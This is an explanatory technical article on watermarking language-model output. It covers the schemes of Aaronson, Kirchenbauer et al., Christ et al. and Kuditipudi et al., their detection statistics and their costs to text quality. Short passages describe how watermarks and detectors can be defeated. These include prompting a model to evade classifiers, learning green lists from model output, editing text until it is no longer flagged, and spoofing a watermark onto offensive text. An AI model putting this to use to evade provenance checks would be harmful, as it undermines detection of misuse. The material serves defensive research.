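# Watermarking language-model text: the schemes of Aaronson, Kirchenbauer et al., Christ, Gunn and Zamir, and Kuditipudi et al.

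## What a text watermark is and how it is tested

A text watermark is a statistical signal in a language model's choice of words. Readers cannot see it, and it uses no hidden characters or labels. Someone who holds a secret value, called the key, can test for the signal from the words alone, and finding it is evidence that the text came from a particular model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, said that such a signal would make it harder to misuse models for plagiarism, mass-produced propaganda and the impersonation of other people's writing. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, add that model companies could use watermarks to keep machine-written text out of the training data of later models.

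### How a language model picks its next word

Language models work in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 tokens or more, and Aaronson gives about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT. Software first turns the prompt into token numbers. In an example from Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (2026), "The capital of Germany is" becomes 785, 6722, 315, 9856, 374. The neural network uses these numbers to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and plausible continuations get high logits.

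A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If token $k$ has logit $l_k$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator or the user chooses, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}.$$

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" and could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Suppose these are the only two likely tokens, with logits of 2 for "grey" and 1 for "overcast". The probability of "grey" is then 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, until the same prompt yields the same answer every time.

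At any temperature above zero, ordinary software outside the neural network draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. All the watermarks described here act at this draw or just before it, so none of them requires retraining the model.

Entropy measures how uncertain the draw is. For probabilities $p_k$ it equals $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, in bits. Two synonyms with a probability of one half each give 1 bit, the same as a fair coin flip. Entropy is much lower when one token is very likely, as in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' example of "Barack", which is almost always followed by "Obama". If "Obama" has probability 0.99 and one other token has the rest, the entropy is 0.08 bits, so a hundred such steps hold about as much uncertainty as eight coin flips. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023)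 also uses empirical entropy, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to the text it actually produced. In the same example, the empirical entropy is 0.014 bits if the model produces "Obama" and 6.6 bits if it produces the other token. The average over many draws approaches the ordinary entropy.

A watermark requires entropy in the model's output. Christ and colleagues point out that if a model has only one possible answer to a prompt, any change to that answer would be noticeable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues add that people and machines complete some texts in the same way, such as "The quick brown fox" or a standard line of code that sums an array, so no test could distinguish their completions. Most prose has more entropy than these examples. Aaronson's August 2026 post, *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, describes nearly every output as one sample from a vast number of possible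 texts, all about equally good.

### The provider, the user and the detector

Kuditipudi and colleagues describe the problem as a protocol between a model provider, a user and a detector. The provider runs the model and shares a key with the detector. The user sends a prompt, receives watermarked text, and then publishes that text, an edited version of it, or something they wrote without help. The detector decides whether the published text is related to the key. Only the user is untrusted, and in their plain-language explainer the user is a student who hopes to cheat on homework. The provider and detector may well be the same company.

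The detector has to recover the provider's random choices months later, without any record of them. Most of the designs do this with a pseudorandom function, which takes the key and an input, typically the few preceding tokens (the context), and returns a number that looks random. The same key and context always give the same number, so a detector with the key can recompute it from the published text. Christ and colleagues use the standard cryptographic definition of a pseudorandom function: any efficient algorithm that can query the function freely has at most a tiny advantage in distinguishing it from a truly random one, and this advantage shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the key length. Kuditipudi and colleagues don't use the context, and instead give the provider and the detector the same long list of random numbers.

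Keeping the key secret is partly a choice. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson said a published key would let anyone run a checker without going through OpenAI's server. But it would also let an attacker keep changing a text until the checker no longer flagged it, or put the watermark into an offensive text to make it look like OpenAI's work.

The detector usually doesn't have the prompt. A student who hands in a generated essay, for example, is unlikely to attach it. The model's probabilities depend on the prompt, so without it the detector cannot compute how likely each word was, and trying every possible prompt is impractical. Kirchenbauer and colleagues want the detector to work without the model as well, because such a test is fast and takes little compute, and a company can publish it while keeping the model private.

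A reader of Aaronson's blog asked how a watermark could survive if someone posted a chatbot's answer without the prompt and the opening paragraph, since every remaining word would then have a different probability from the one it had when the model produced it. Aaronson replied that this was, in a sense, the main technical problem his scheme solved. The provider favours some token sequences over others using a rule that involves the key but neither the prompt nor the probabilities, so the detector needs only the tokens to check that rule.

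### Detection as a hypothesis test

The detector's null hypothesis is that the text is unrelated to the key. This covers everything people write unaided and the output of other models. The detector uses the text and the key to compute a score that tends to be large for watermarked text. The p-value is the probability that a text unrelated to the key would score at least as high.

Suppose the key assigns heads or tails with equal probability to each token at each position, and the provider chooses heads more often where the model leaves a choice. The detector counts heads. In 100 tokens written without knowledge of the key, it should find about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A count of 56 is unremarkable, since 56 or more heads occur by chance about one time in seven. A count of 70 is four standard deviations above the average and has a p-value of about 0.00004. Kirchenbauer and colleagues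 also use a threshold of four standard deviations in their examples. By the normal approximation, this threshold gives a false positive, a flag on text unrelated to the key, about 3 times in 100,000.

A stricter threshold produces more false negatives, which are watermarked texts that the detector misses. If a weak watermark raises the chance of heads only to 0.6, a text of 100 tokens averages 60 heads and reaches the threshold of 70 about one time in forty, so the detector misses nearly all such texts. A text of 1,000 tokens averages 600 heads, while the threshold of four standard deviations above chance is only 564, so the detector misses about one text in a hundred at the same false positive rate. The signal grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the noise grows only with its square root, so short watermarked texts are hard to detect under every scheme.

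In real text, the coin flips are not all independent. A phrase that occurs five times gives the same flip five times, so a repetitive human text could collect many heads by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated sequence once. For more complicated scores, there may be no simple formula for what chance would produce, so Kuditipudi and colleagues draw fresh random keys and score the same text under each. If the true key gives a more extreme score than all 999 random keys, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

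A p-value is not the probability that a person wrote the text. If a university tests 10,000 essays, of which 100 carry a watermark, and flags every p-value below 0.01, it should expect 99 false flags among the other 9,900. Even if it catches all 100 watermarked essays, about half of its accusations will be wrong. With a threshold of four standard deviations, it should expect less than one false flag. Anthropic writes that a checker with the key can estimate the probability that Claude generated a text, but this also requires an estimate of how common such texts are among those tested. It does state that a match cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and that the absence of a match does not show that a person wrote the text.

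### Why not a classifier, or a database?

A classifier is a program trained on examples of human and machine text to tell the two apart. It needs no key and no cooperation from the model's provider, which Kuditipudi and colleagues concede is an advantage. Its weakness is its false positive rate. Wang (2025), in *Lecture 14 Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*, explains that a classifier's error rate is estimated from a sample of human texts and holds for writing like that sample, while a watermark's error rate holds for any fixed text because the randomness is in the key, not the writer. Christ and colleagues cite evidence that AI detectors more often misclassify the work of non-native English writers as machine-written. An unusual style doesn't make a false positive more likely with a watermark, because the key is unrelated to style.

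In 2023 Christ and colleagues also expected classifiers to become hopeless as model text came closer to human text. A paraphrasing model had already fooled several, and simply telling GPT-4 to evade detection could fool GPTZero, a popular one. Their prediction has not quite come true. In August 2026 Aaronson was still sending colleagues who suspected their students to Pangram, a commercial classifier, as a first line of defence. According to Anthropic, such software works because models have verbal habits, such as frequent use of the word "quietly".

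A provider could also store every output and look up suspicious texts. Aaronson said in his lecture that high-stakes police cases might even require this, but he had two reasons for not relying on it. First, it is hard to answer whether the model produced a given text without potentially revealing how other people have been using the model. Second, the model produces some texts only because they are so probable. A list of the first hundred prime numbers may well be in the database, but a match would not show where a particular copy came from. In 2026 Tim McCormack, commenting on Aaronson's post, suggested storing only digests of short chunks of each output. This would partly address the privacy problem, but the prime numbers would still match, and changing one word in a chunk would change its digest.

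### Four works and the choice between them

Aaronson gave his lecture in November 2022, while on leave at OpenAI, where the engineer Hendrik Kirchner had already built a prototype. Aaronson never wrote the paper. He explained in 2026 that by the time he sat down to write it, other researchers seemed to have absorbed the scheme and moved on. Others have had to work from his talks. The law firm Cravath (2023), for example, based an explainer on a talk he gave in August 2023. Aaronson believes his was the first watermark for large language models, though Kuditipudi and colleagues point to an older one for machine translation.

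Three papers followed within eight months. Kirchenbauer and colleagues released theirs in January 2023, and Zhang (2023) lists it in lecture slides as an outstanding paper of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Christ, Gunn and Zamir released theirs in May 2023 and published it at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2024. Kuditipudi and colleagues released theirs in July 2023.

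The schemes differ in what the provider changes. The scheme of Kirchenbauer et al. raises the probabilities of a keyed subset of the vocabulary before the draw. The other three leave the probabilities alone and change only the source of the randomness. Anthropic describes Claude's watermark, which is based on Aaronson's, as working the same way.

A watermark can leave a detectable trace without altering any probability, as an example from Wang's lecture shows. One can simulate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time by drawing a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calling the result heads whenever $u$ is below 0.7. Anyone who knows $u$ can predict the result of what otherwise looks like an ordinary biased coin flip. If a pseudorandom function supplies $u$ for each flip, the coin still looks the same to anyone without the key, but a key holder can check whether a long run of results matches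 the function's numbers.

Aaronson says that his scheme does not change the model's probabilities, which is correct for a single token, averaged over keys. Kuditipudi and colleagues nevertheless class it with the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues as one that distorts the output, because they consider whole texts. When the same few words recur in a text, the function returns the same numbers as before, so the second draw is not independent of the first.

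## Green lists: favouring a keyed subset of the vocabulary

In the watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues released in January 2023, the provider's software colours every token in the vocabulary green or red before each draw, then makes the green tokens more likely to be drawn. The colours depend on the preceding text, so they change from one position to the next. The detector recomputes the colours and looks for an excess of green tokens, like the excess of heads in the earlier coin example.

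### The hard rule and the soft rule

The software goes through the same steps for every new token:

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. The software hashes the previous token, which turns it into a number that looks random but is always the same for that token. The number seeds a random number generator.
3. The generator puts a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary on the green list and the rest on the red list. With 50,000 tokens and $\gamma = 0.25$, the green list has 12,500 tokens.
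4. The software changes the probabilities in favour of the green list and draws the next token.

A provider who wants to keep the lists secret replaces the plain hash with a pseudorandom function of a key and the previous token.

Under the hard rule, the software never draws a red token. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a person would avoid red for $T$ tokens in a row with probability $1/2^T$, so even a sentence or two with no red tokens is strong evidence of a watermark. The rule causes problems when only one continuation makes sense. The list after "Barack" is always the same for a given key, and with half of all keys "Obama" is red, so a model using one of those keys could never write the former president's name.

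The soft rule adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token and leaves the red logits alone. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, write the result in terms of probabilities. Let $\alpha = e^\delta$, and let $P_G$ be the total probability that the model originally gave to green tokens. Then

$$\hat p_k = \frac{\alpha\, p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)P_G} \ \text{ if } k \text{ is green}, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)P_G} \ \text{ if } k \text{ is red}.$$

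For $\delta = 2$, a common choice, $\alpha$ is about 7.4. The table gives the probability, calculated with the formula, of drawing the likelier of two tokens of different colours.

| Draw | No watermark | Likelier token is green | Likelier token is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good synonyms | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| "grey" (likelier) or "overcast" | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| "Obama" (likelier) or one other token | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.93 |

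The hard rule would put 1 and 0 in the last two columns of every row. Under the soft rule, "Obama" is on the red list but remains more likely than the green alternative, because its logit starts 4.6 higher and the bonus is only 2. "Grey" leads "overcast" by only 1, so the same bonus puts "overcast" ahead.

Wouters (2024), in *Optimizing Watermarks for Large Language Models*, gives the resulting rise in the probability of drawing green as

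$$\frac{P_G(1-P_G)(\alpha-1)}{1-P_G+\alpha P_G}.$$

At $\delta = 2$ this rise is largest, at 0.46, when $P_G$ is 0.27, as it is when "overcast" is green. It is only 0.06 when "Obama" is red and its rival is green. The soft rule can still do harm when the next token is nearly forced, because it can multiply the chance of a wrong token by up to 7.4, so a chance of 1 in 100 becomes 7 in 100. The difference stops mattering only when the original chance is far below 1 in 100.

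### Counting green tokens

The detector rebuilds the green list at each position from the token before it and counts how many tokens are green. If the text has $T$ tokens, of which $|s|_G$ are green, the score is

$$z = \frac{|s|_G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what is expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count under chance. Under the hard rule with $\gamma = 0.5$, a text reaches $z = 4$ after 16 tokens, all of them green. Under the soft rule it takes more tokens, and how many more depends on the entropy of the text.

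Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate the test with a 36-token passage from the open model OPT-6.7B, using $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 2$. The detector finds 28 green tokens, where 9 would be expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The formula gives $z = 19/2.6 \approx 7.3$, although the paper reports 7.4, with a p-value of $6 \times 10^{-14}$. Without the watermark, the model's answer to the same prompt has $z = 0.31$.

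That p-value comes from the normal approximation, which is inaccurate this far from the mean in such a short text. The exact binomial probability of 28 or more green tokens out of 36 is about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, several hundred times larger. The difference would not change the decision here, but a provider who sets a very strict threshold for short texts should use the exact probability.

The formula does not contain $\delta$, so a provider can use a small bias for code and a larger one for prose, or adjust the bias later, without changing the detector.

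### How much context to hash

The January 2023 experiments hash only one previous token, which makes the lists fairly easy to learn. After "the", the model always favours the same part of the vocabulary, so someone who collects enough of its output can notice which words follow "the" too often. Hashing the previous $h$ tokens gives every sequence of $h$ tokens its own list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that tabulating all the lists by brute force would mean submitting $|V|^{1+h}$ tokens to a detector, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion at $h = 1$ and 125 trillion at $h = 2$. But one edited word also changes the lists for the next $h$ tokens, so they suggest $h = 2$ or 3 as a compromise.

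*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same group, compares the one-token version, named LeftHash, with another named SelfHash. In SelfHash, the colour of a candidate token depends on the candidate itself as well as the text before it, with a context of four tokens. The seed is the smallest hash value in this window, so many edits to the window leave the colour unchanged. The researchers still use LeftHash for most of their tests, with $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 2$, and describe this watermark as highly detectable with a marginal loss of quality.

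Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, use no context to choose the green list. Their Unigram-Watermark draws one list from the key and keeps it for every position in every text. As before, the scheme biases the model towards green tokens and counts them to detect the watermark. An edit can then change the colour of only the edited token, which is why they can prove the scheme twice as robust to edits as the version that uses one token of context.

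This makes the list easier to discover. An attacker no longer has to study what follows each word, because counting which words the model overuses will begin to reveal the list. Zhao and colleagues answer that a useful attack is surprisingly hard without access to the original model, and that a provider could replace the list from time to time. The detector would then have to test old texts against every past list.

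The fixed list also makes the green-token count noisier in ordinary writing. If "the" is green, it is green every time, so a human text in which "the" makes up a twentieth of the tokens has a sizeable surplus of green tokens. Their bound on the score of an unwatermarked text therefore grows with its repetition, and they recommend a threshold of $z = 6$ in practice.

### Spike entropy and the expected number of green tokens

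Ordinary entropy does not quite predict how many green tokens the soft rule will produce. What matters is how much of the probability sits on one or a few tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure this with the spike entropy,

$$S(p, m) = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1 + m\,p_k}.$$

Each token contributes its probability, divided by a factor that grows with that probability. If one token has all the probability, the sum is $1/(1+m)$, its minimum. If all $N$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, it is $N/(N+m)$, which is almost 1. The number $m$, the modulus, depends on the settings of the watermark:

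$$m = \frac{(1-\gamma)(\alpha-1)}{1+(\alpha-1)\gamma}.$$

Theorem 4.2 in their paper concerns a watermarked text of $T$ tokens whose average spike entropy is at least $S^\star$. The expected number of green tokens satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,|s|_G \;\ge\; qT, \qquad q = \frac{\gamma\alpha}{1+(\alpha-1)\gamma}\,S^\star,$$

and the variance is at most $Tq(1-q)$.

To prove the first part, suppose token $k$ is green. Its new probability is $\alpha p_k$ divided by the sum of all the reweighted probabilities. For a large vocabulary, the average of this sum over random lists in which $k$ is green is $1+(\alpha-1)\gamma+(\alpha-1)(1-\gamma)p_k$. Because $1/x$ is convex, the average new probability is at least $\alpha p_k$ divided by this average sum. Token $k$ is green with probability $\gamma$, so multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding up over all tokens gives a lower bound on the chance of drawing green.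 Dividing top and bottom by $1+(\alpha-1)\gamma$ expresses this bound in terms of the spike entropy.

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$, the modulus is 0.76 and the spike entropy lies between 0.57 and 1. The theorem's lower bound on the green probability is then 0.88 when all tokens are equally likely and 0.50, the chance rate, when the next token is certain. For the choice between "grey" and "overcast", the bound is 0.61, while the true average over random lists is 0.67. For "Obama", the bound is 0.51, so hundreds of such tokens add almost nothing to the score.

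To check the theorem, they had OPT-1.3B, a smaller model of the same family, continue news articles, producing about 500 texts of 200 tokens each. The average spike entropy was 0.807, for which the theorem predicts an average of at least 142.2 green tokens per text, compared with 100 by chance. The observed average was 159.5. The bound is quite tight for small $\delta$ but loose for larger values.

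### Detection rates and failures on OPT-1.3B

Kirchenbauer and colleagues then measured the share of watermarked texts that pass the threshold. Each row of the table gives this share for roughly 500 texts of about 200 tokens. The results date from 2023 and come from a small model.

| $\delta$ | $\gamma$ | Detected at $z = 4$ | Detected at $z = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
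| 2 | 0.50 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 99.8% |

No human text crossed either threshold in these runs. But a sample of about 500 can only rule out false positive rates above roughly 0.6%, so the figure of 3 in 100,000 for $z = 4$ comes from the theory.

The detection rate also depends on how the software picks tokens. The rows above use random draws. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and chooses the one with the highest total score. The bonus for green tokens counts towards that score, so the search finds sentences that are both fluent and mostly green. With eight candidates, detection at $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ rose from 76.7% to 87.3%.

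At $\delta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ the detector missed 1.6% of texts. This is close to the 1.4% that follows from the theorem for a text of average entropy, but the agreement is partly luck. If every text had produced about the observed 159.5 green tokens, the detector would have missed fewer than one in a million. The misses came from texts with unusually low entropy, and the detector caught every text in the three quarters with the highest spike entropy.

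Detection typically fails on memorised text and on text that follows a template. Asked to continue a sports report, the model reproduced a player's quotation almost word for word from the original article, with or without the watermark. The spike entropy was 0.58, barely above the minimum, and the score was −1.13, or about 92 green tokens out of 200. A templated ice hockey bulletin, full of dates and times in different time zones, scored 2.40. By contrast, a passage about the Bee Gees that the model largely made up scored 12.73, or about 190 green tokens. Missing the sports report is arguably no great loss, since people wrote most of those words.

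### What the bias does to the text

Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure quality mainly by perplexity, the exponential of the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of a text, where $p$ is the probability a model gives each token. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and higher values mean that the text was less predictable. The watermark has no effect on perplexity when the next token is certain, or when all tokens are equally likely, since any green token is then as probable as any red one. It raises perplexity in the cases between these two.

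Theorem 4.3 bounds this cost for a single token, averaged over random green lists:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k \hat p_k \ln p_k\Big] \;\le\; \big(1+(\alpha-1)\gamma\big)\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

The printed formula appears to be missing the minus signs on both sides, and it is false without them. The proof shows that the watermark multiplies a token's average probability by at most $1+(\alpha-1)\gamma$, which supports the version above. The authors call the quantity perplexity, but it is the logarithm of perplexity.

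The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$, it allows the expected surprise to grow by a factor of 4.2. In the draw between "grey" and "overcast", the surprise is 0.58 without the watermark and averages 0.64 with it, well below the bound of 2.44.

Zhao and colleagues prove a different guarantee, which holds for any particular green list. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is at most the smaller of $\delta$ and $\delta^2/8$ per token. At $\delta = 2$ this is 0.5. Divergences add up over a text, so the bound for 200 tokens is 100, which is far too weak to imply that watermarked text is indistinguishable from ordinary text. In a small test, crowd workers rated 100 watermarked and 100 ordinary texts from LLaMA-7B almost equally, at 3.665 and 3.660 out of 5.

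The provider's choice of $\delta$ trades detectability against text quality, since raising it increases both the average $z$ and the perplexity. In the OPT-1.3B experiments, a small green list ($\gamma = 0.1$) gave the best trade-offs when tokens were sampled at random, while beam search with eight candidates reached high scores with almost no increase in perplexity. But perplexity can be a misleading measure of quality. One watermarked text in the paper's appendix has a very low perplexity of 1.48 even though it consists mostly of the phrase "Haley's, 77" repeated.

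Wouters calls the soft rule a heuristic and derives a better rule. At each step, the software estimates how much a green token would raise the log-perplexity. It applies the hard rule if the increase is below a set limit and otherwise leaves the probabilities unchanged. No other rule that scales all green probabilities by one factor and all red ones by another can produce more green tokens on average at the same expected log-perplexity. Wouters warns that a rule that is optimal for one measure of quality need not be optimal for another.

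Kirchenbauer and colleagues expected little harm to factual accuracy. They argued that if the model is sure of a fact, the bias will not change its answer, and if it is unsure, the green list is as likely to favour the truth as an error. The second half of this argument is wrong whenever the model leans towards the truth. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.73 and a wrong one 0.27, as with "grey" and "overcast". At $\delta = 2$, the correct token's probability rises to 0.95 if it alone is green and drops to 0.27 if it alone is red. Averaged over all colourings, it falls from 0.73 to 0.67.

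Their own experiment showed this kind of loss. On 50,000 trivia questions, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 37.4% to 33.6% for one model and from 29.6% to 25.9% for another. They regard short factual answers as close to a worst case. The watermark in those answers was also too weak to detect, with average scores below 0.5.

### Costs measured in 2025 and 2026

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured factual harm most directly, in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*. They gave three open models from 2024 a Wikipedia passage and asked questions whose answers were in it, with 1,000 questions in each condition. They compared the answers with and without a watermark, after adjusting its strength to reach a chosen detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with the soft green-list rule.

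| Model | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 14.4 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.3 | 13.7 | 22.7 |

At 90% detection, perplexity rose from 1.45 to 12.98. The low starting value explains much of the damage, because a model that answers from a passage has few free choices and a provider needs a very strong bias to make the watermark detectable. An essay would need a much weaker bias. The damage was greatest for numbers and dates. When Ye and colleagues exempted names, numbers and other factual tokens from the bias and strengthened it elsewhere to keep detection at 90%, the loss on Llama fell from 12.9 points to 2.4, so most of the errors came from the bias directly replacing a right token with a wrong one. The rest came from earlier word choices, after which the model attended less to the passage.

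SWEET, a variant that marks only high-entropy tokens, did not help in this test. It lost 15.0 to 15.7 points at 90% detection, compared with 3.6 to 4.1 points for Gumbel sampling, the rule behind Aaronson's scheme.

Code is also hard to watermark. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), Fernandez, Sander and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite short Python programs with various watermarks, then ran the programs' tests. As the watermark grew stronger, the share of working programs fell more steeply with green lists than with most of the alternatives. Larger models were generally harder to watermark because their output had less entropy.

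The same bias can also affect models very differently. *Watermarkability* (2026) reports a test of a fixed green list at $\delta = 20$, which is practically the hard rule. Perplexity fell by about 9% on OPT-125M, a tiny model from the same family as those in the 2023 experiments, but grew by a factor of 3.6 on the newer Qwen3-8B. The 2023 OPT results, in which some settings seemed to do little harm, are therefore a poor guide to the effect on current models.

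In some tests, green lists barely reduce the quality of a model's output. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that they substantially worsen perplexity but have a negligible effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, where each answer is a single letter and the bias has little text to change. In *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model translated German into English. Its score for overlap with reference translations was 7.62 without a watermark, 7.19 with changing green lists and 8.16 with a fixed list. A watermark is unlikely to improve translation, so differences of this size are probably noise.

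Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2026) leave green lists out of their comparisons in *TextSeal* because of this bias. They want a watermark that preserves each token's probability on average over keys. A variant by Xie and colleagues meets that condition with coloured lists and adds no bonus to any token. It takes a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1, draws a green token if the number is at most $P_G$, the total probability of the green tokens, and draws a red one otherwise, keeping the model's original proportions within each colour. Green tokens are then no more common than in the model's ordinary output. The detector instead uses the pseudorandom numbers for the green tokens, which are lower in watermarked text than they would be by chance.

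## Aaronson's scheme: replacing the random draw with keyed numbers

Aaronson's scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but replaces the random draw. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number for each possible next token, then chooses a token based on these numbers and the probabilities. The choices look random to a user, but a detector with the key can recompute the numbers and find that they are unusually high for the chosen tokens.

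### Choosing a token

The software repeats three steps for every new token:

1. The model computes the probability $p_i$ of each token $i$ as usual, including any adjustment for temperature.
2. A pseudorandom function takes the key, the few preceding tokens and the candidate token $i$, and returns a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1.
3. The software picks the token with the largest value of $r_i^{1/p_i}$.

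Aaronson told Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, that he found this rule by writing down the properties he wanted and working backwards. At the time, the function took five tokens as input, the candidate and the four before it.

If several tokens are equally likely, they have the same exponent, and the scheme picks the one with the highest number. Otherwise, the less likely tokens have larger exponents. Raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so the scheme picks an unlikely token only if its number is very close to 1.

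Suppose "The weather today was cold and" has three possible continuations, and the function returns the numbers in the third column.

| Token | $p_i$ | $r_i$ | $r_i^{1/p_i}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grey" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| "overcast" | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "windy" | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The software writes "overcast". Although "grey" was twice as likely, its number was only 0.60, so any number above 0.775 was enough for "overcast" to be chosen instead. A nearly certain token is much harder to displace. If "Obama" has probability 0.99 and a number of 0.5, the only other possible token needs a number above 0.993 to be chosen.

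### Why each token keeps its probability

To anyone without the key, the numbers $r_i$ look independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Assume that they are, and define

$$t_i = \frac{-\ln r_i}{p_i}.$$

Since $-t_i$ is the logarithm of $r_i^{1/p_i}$, the token with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$ has the smallest $t_i$. The probability that $t_i$ exceeds some value $t$ is the probability that $r_i$ is below $e^{-p_i t}$, which is $e^{-p_i t}$. So $t_i$ is an exponential random variable with rate $p_i$. It behaves like the time until an alarm clock rings, if the clock is equally likely to ring at any moment until it does, and the clocks of likelier tokens tend to ring sooner. Goldwasser's *Watermarking Large Language Models* describes the draw as a race between such clocks.

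Token $i$ wins if its clock rings at some time $t$ while all the others are still silent. The probability of this is

$$\int_0^\infty p_i e^{-p_i t} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-p_j t}\, dt = p_i \int_0^\infty e^{-t}\, dt = p_i.$$

The exponents add up to $-t$ because the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, the clocks ring at 1.02 for "grey", 0.65 for "overcast" and 4.82 for "windy".

This proof covers one token, averaged over keys, and not a whole text in which a context repeats.

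The name Gumbel comes from taking the logarithm once more:

$$-\ln t_i = \ln p_i - \ln(-\ln r_i).$$

The last term, $-\ln(-\ln r_i)$, follows the Gumbel distribution. The Gumbel-max trick, a standard way to sample from a list of probabilities, adds independent Gumbel noise to each $\ln p_i$ and picks the token with the largest sum. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, writes Aaronson's rule in this form, and Fu (2024), in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method*, points out that the scheme is essentially the same trick. The software can skip the softmax, since $\ln p_i$ equals the logit divided by the temperature, minus a constant that is the same for every token.

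Aaronson calls his scheme the Gumbel Softmax Scheme in *Theory and AI Alignment*. Others call it exponential minimum sampling, or EXP, after the smallest $t_i$.

### Scoring a text

For each token in a text, the detector recomputes the number that the key assigns to it after the tokens before it. If these numbers are $r_1, \dots, r_T$, the score is

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{1}{1-r_t}.$$

A keyed number of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the score, 0.9 adds 2.3 and 0.99 adds 4.6. In the weather example, "overcast" adds 1.90. If a person had written "grey" there instead, it would have added 0.92.

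The formula uses neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. With a different prompt, another token might have been chosen, but its number would also tend to be high. If someone posts an excerpt that omits the start of the text, the detector can still score every token except the excerpt's first four, whose full context is missing.

When a writer does not know the key, each $r_t$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Each term of the score is then an exponential variable with mean 1 and variance 1. The sum of $T$ independent terms follows a Gamma distribution with mean $T$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{T}$. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, use it to compute an exact p-value. For a score of $s$,

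$$\text{p-value} = \frac{\Gamma(T,s)}{\Gamma(T)} = e^{-s}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{s^k}{k!},$$

where $\Gamma(T,s)$ is the upper incomplete gamma function.

The exact formula matters because the Gamma distribution has a longer upper tail than the normal distribution. For 100 tokens, a threshold four standard deviations above the mean is 140. The normal approximation gives a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, but the true rate is about 16 in 100,000. To lower the true rate to 3 in 100,000, the provider has to raise the threshold to about 145.

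Even this calculation assumes that the numbers in a text are independent, and repeated phrases break that assumption. Fernandez and colleagues tested the calculation on 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens with ten keys, which gave a million results for each setting. Earlier studies had checked only about 500 unmarked texts. The normal approximation greatly understated the false positive rate, both for Aaronson's scheme and for green lists. The exact formulas came closer to the measured rate, and they almost matched it when the detector also counted each combination of context and token only once. The version that uses no context still produced slightly more false positives than predicted.

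### What a marked token scores

The time at which the first clock rings is exponential with rate 1, whichever token wins. If the winner has probability $p$ and its clock rings at time $t$, its number is $r = e^{-pt}$, so

$$P(r \le x) = x^{1/p}.$$

When $1/p$ is a whole number $n$, the winning token's number has the same distribution as the largest of $n$ independent uniform numbers. For example, if the winning token had probability 1/4, its number is distributed like the largest of four.

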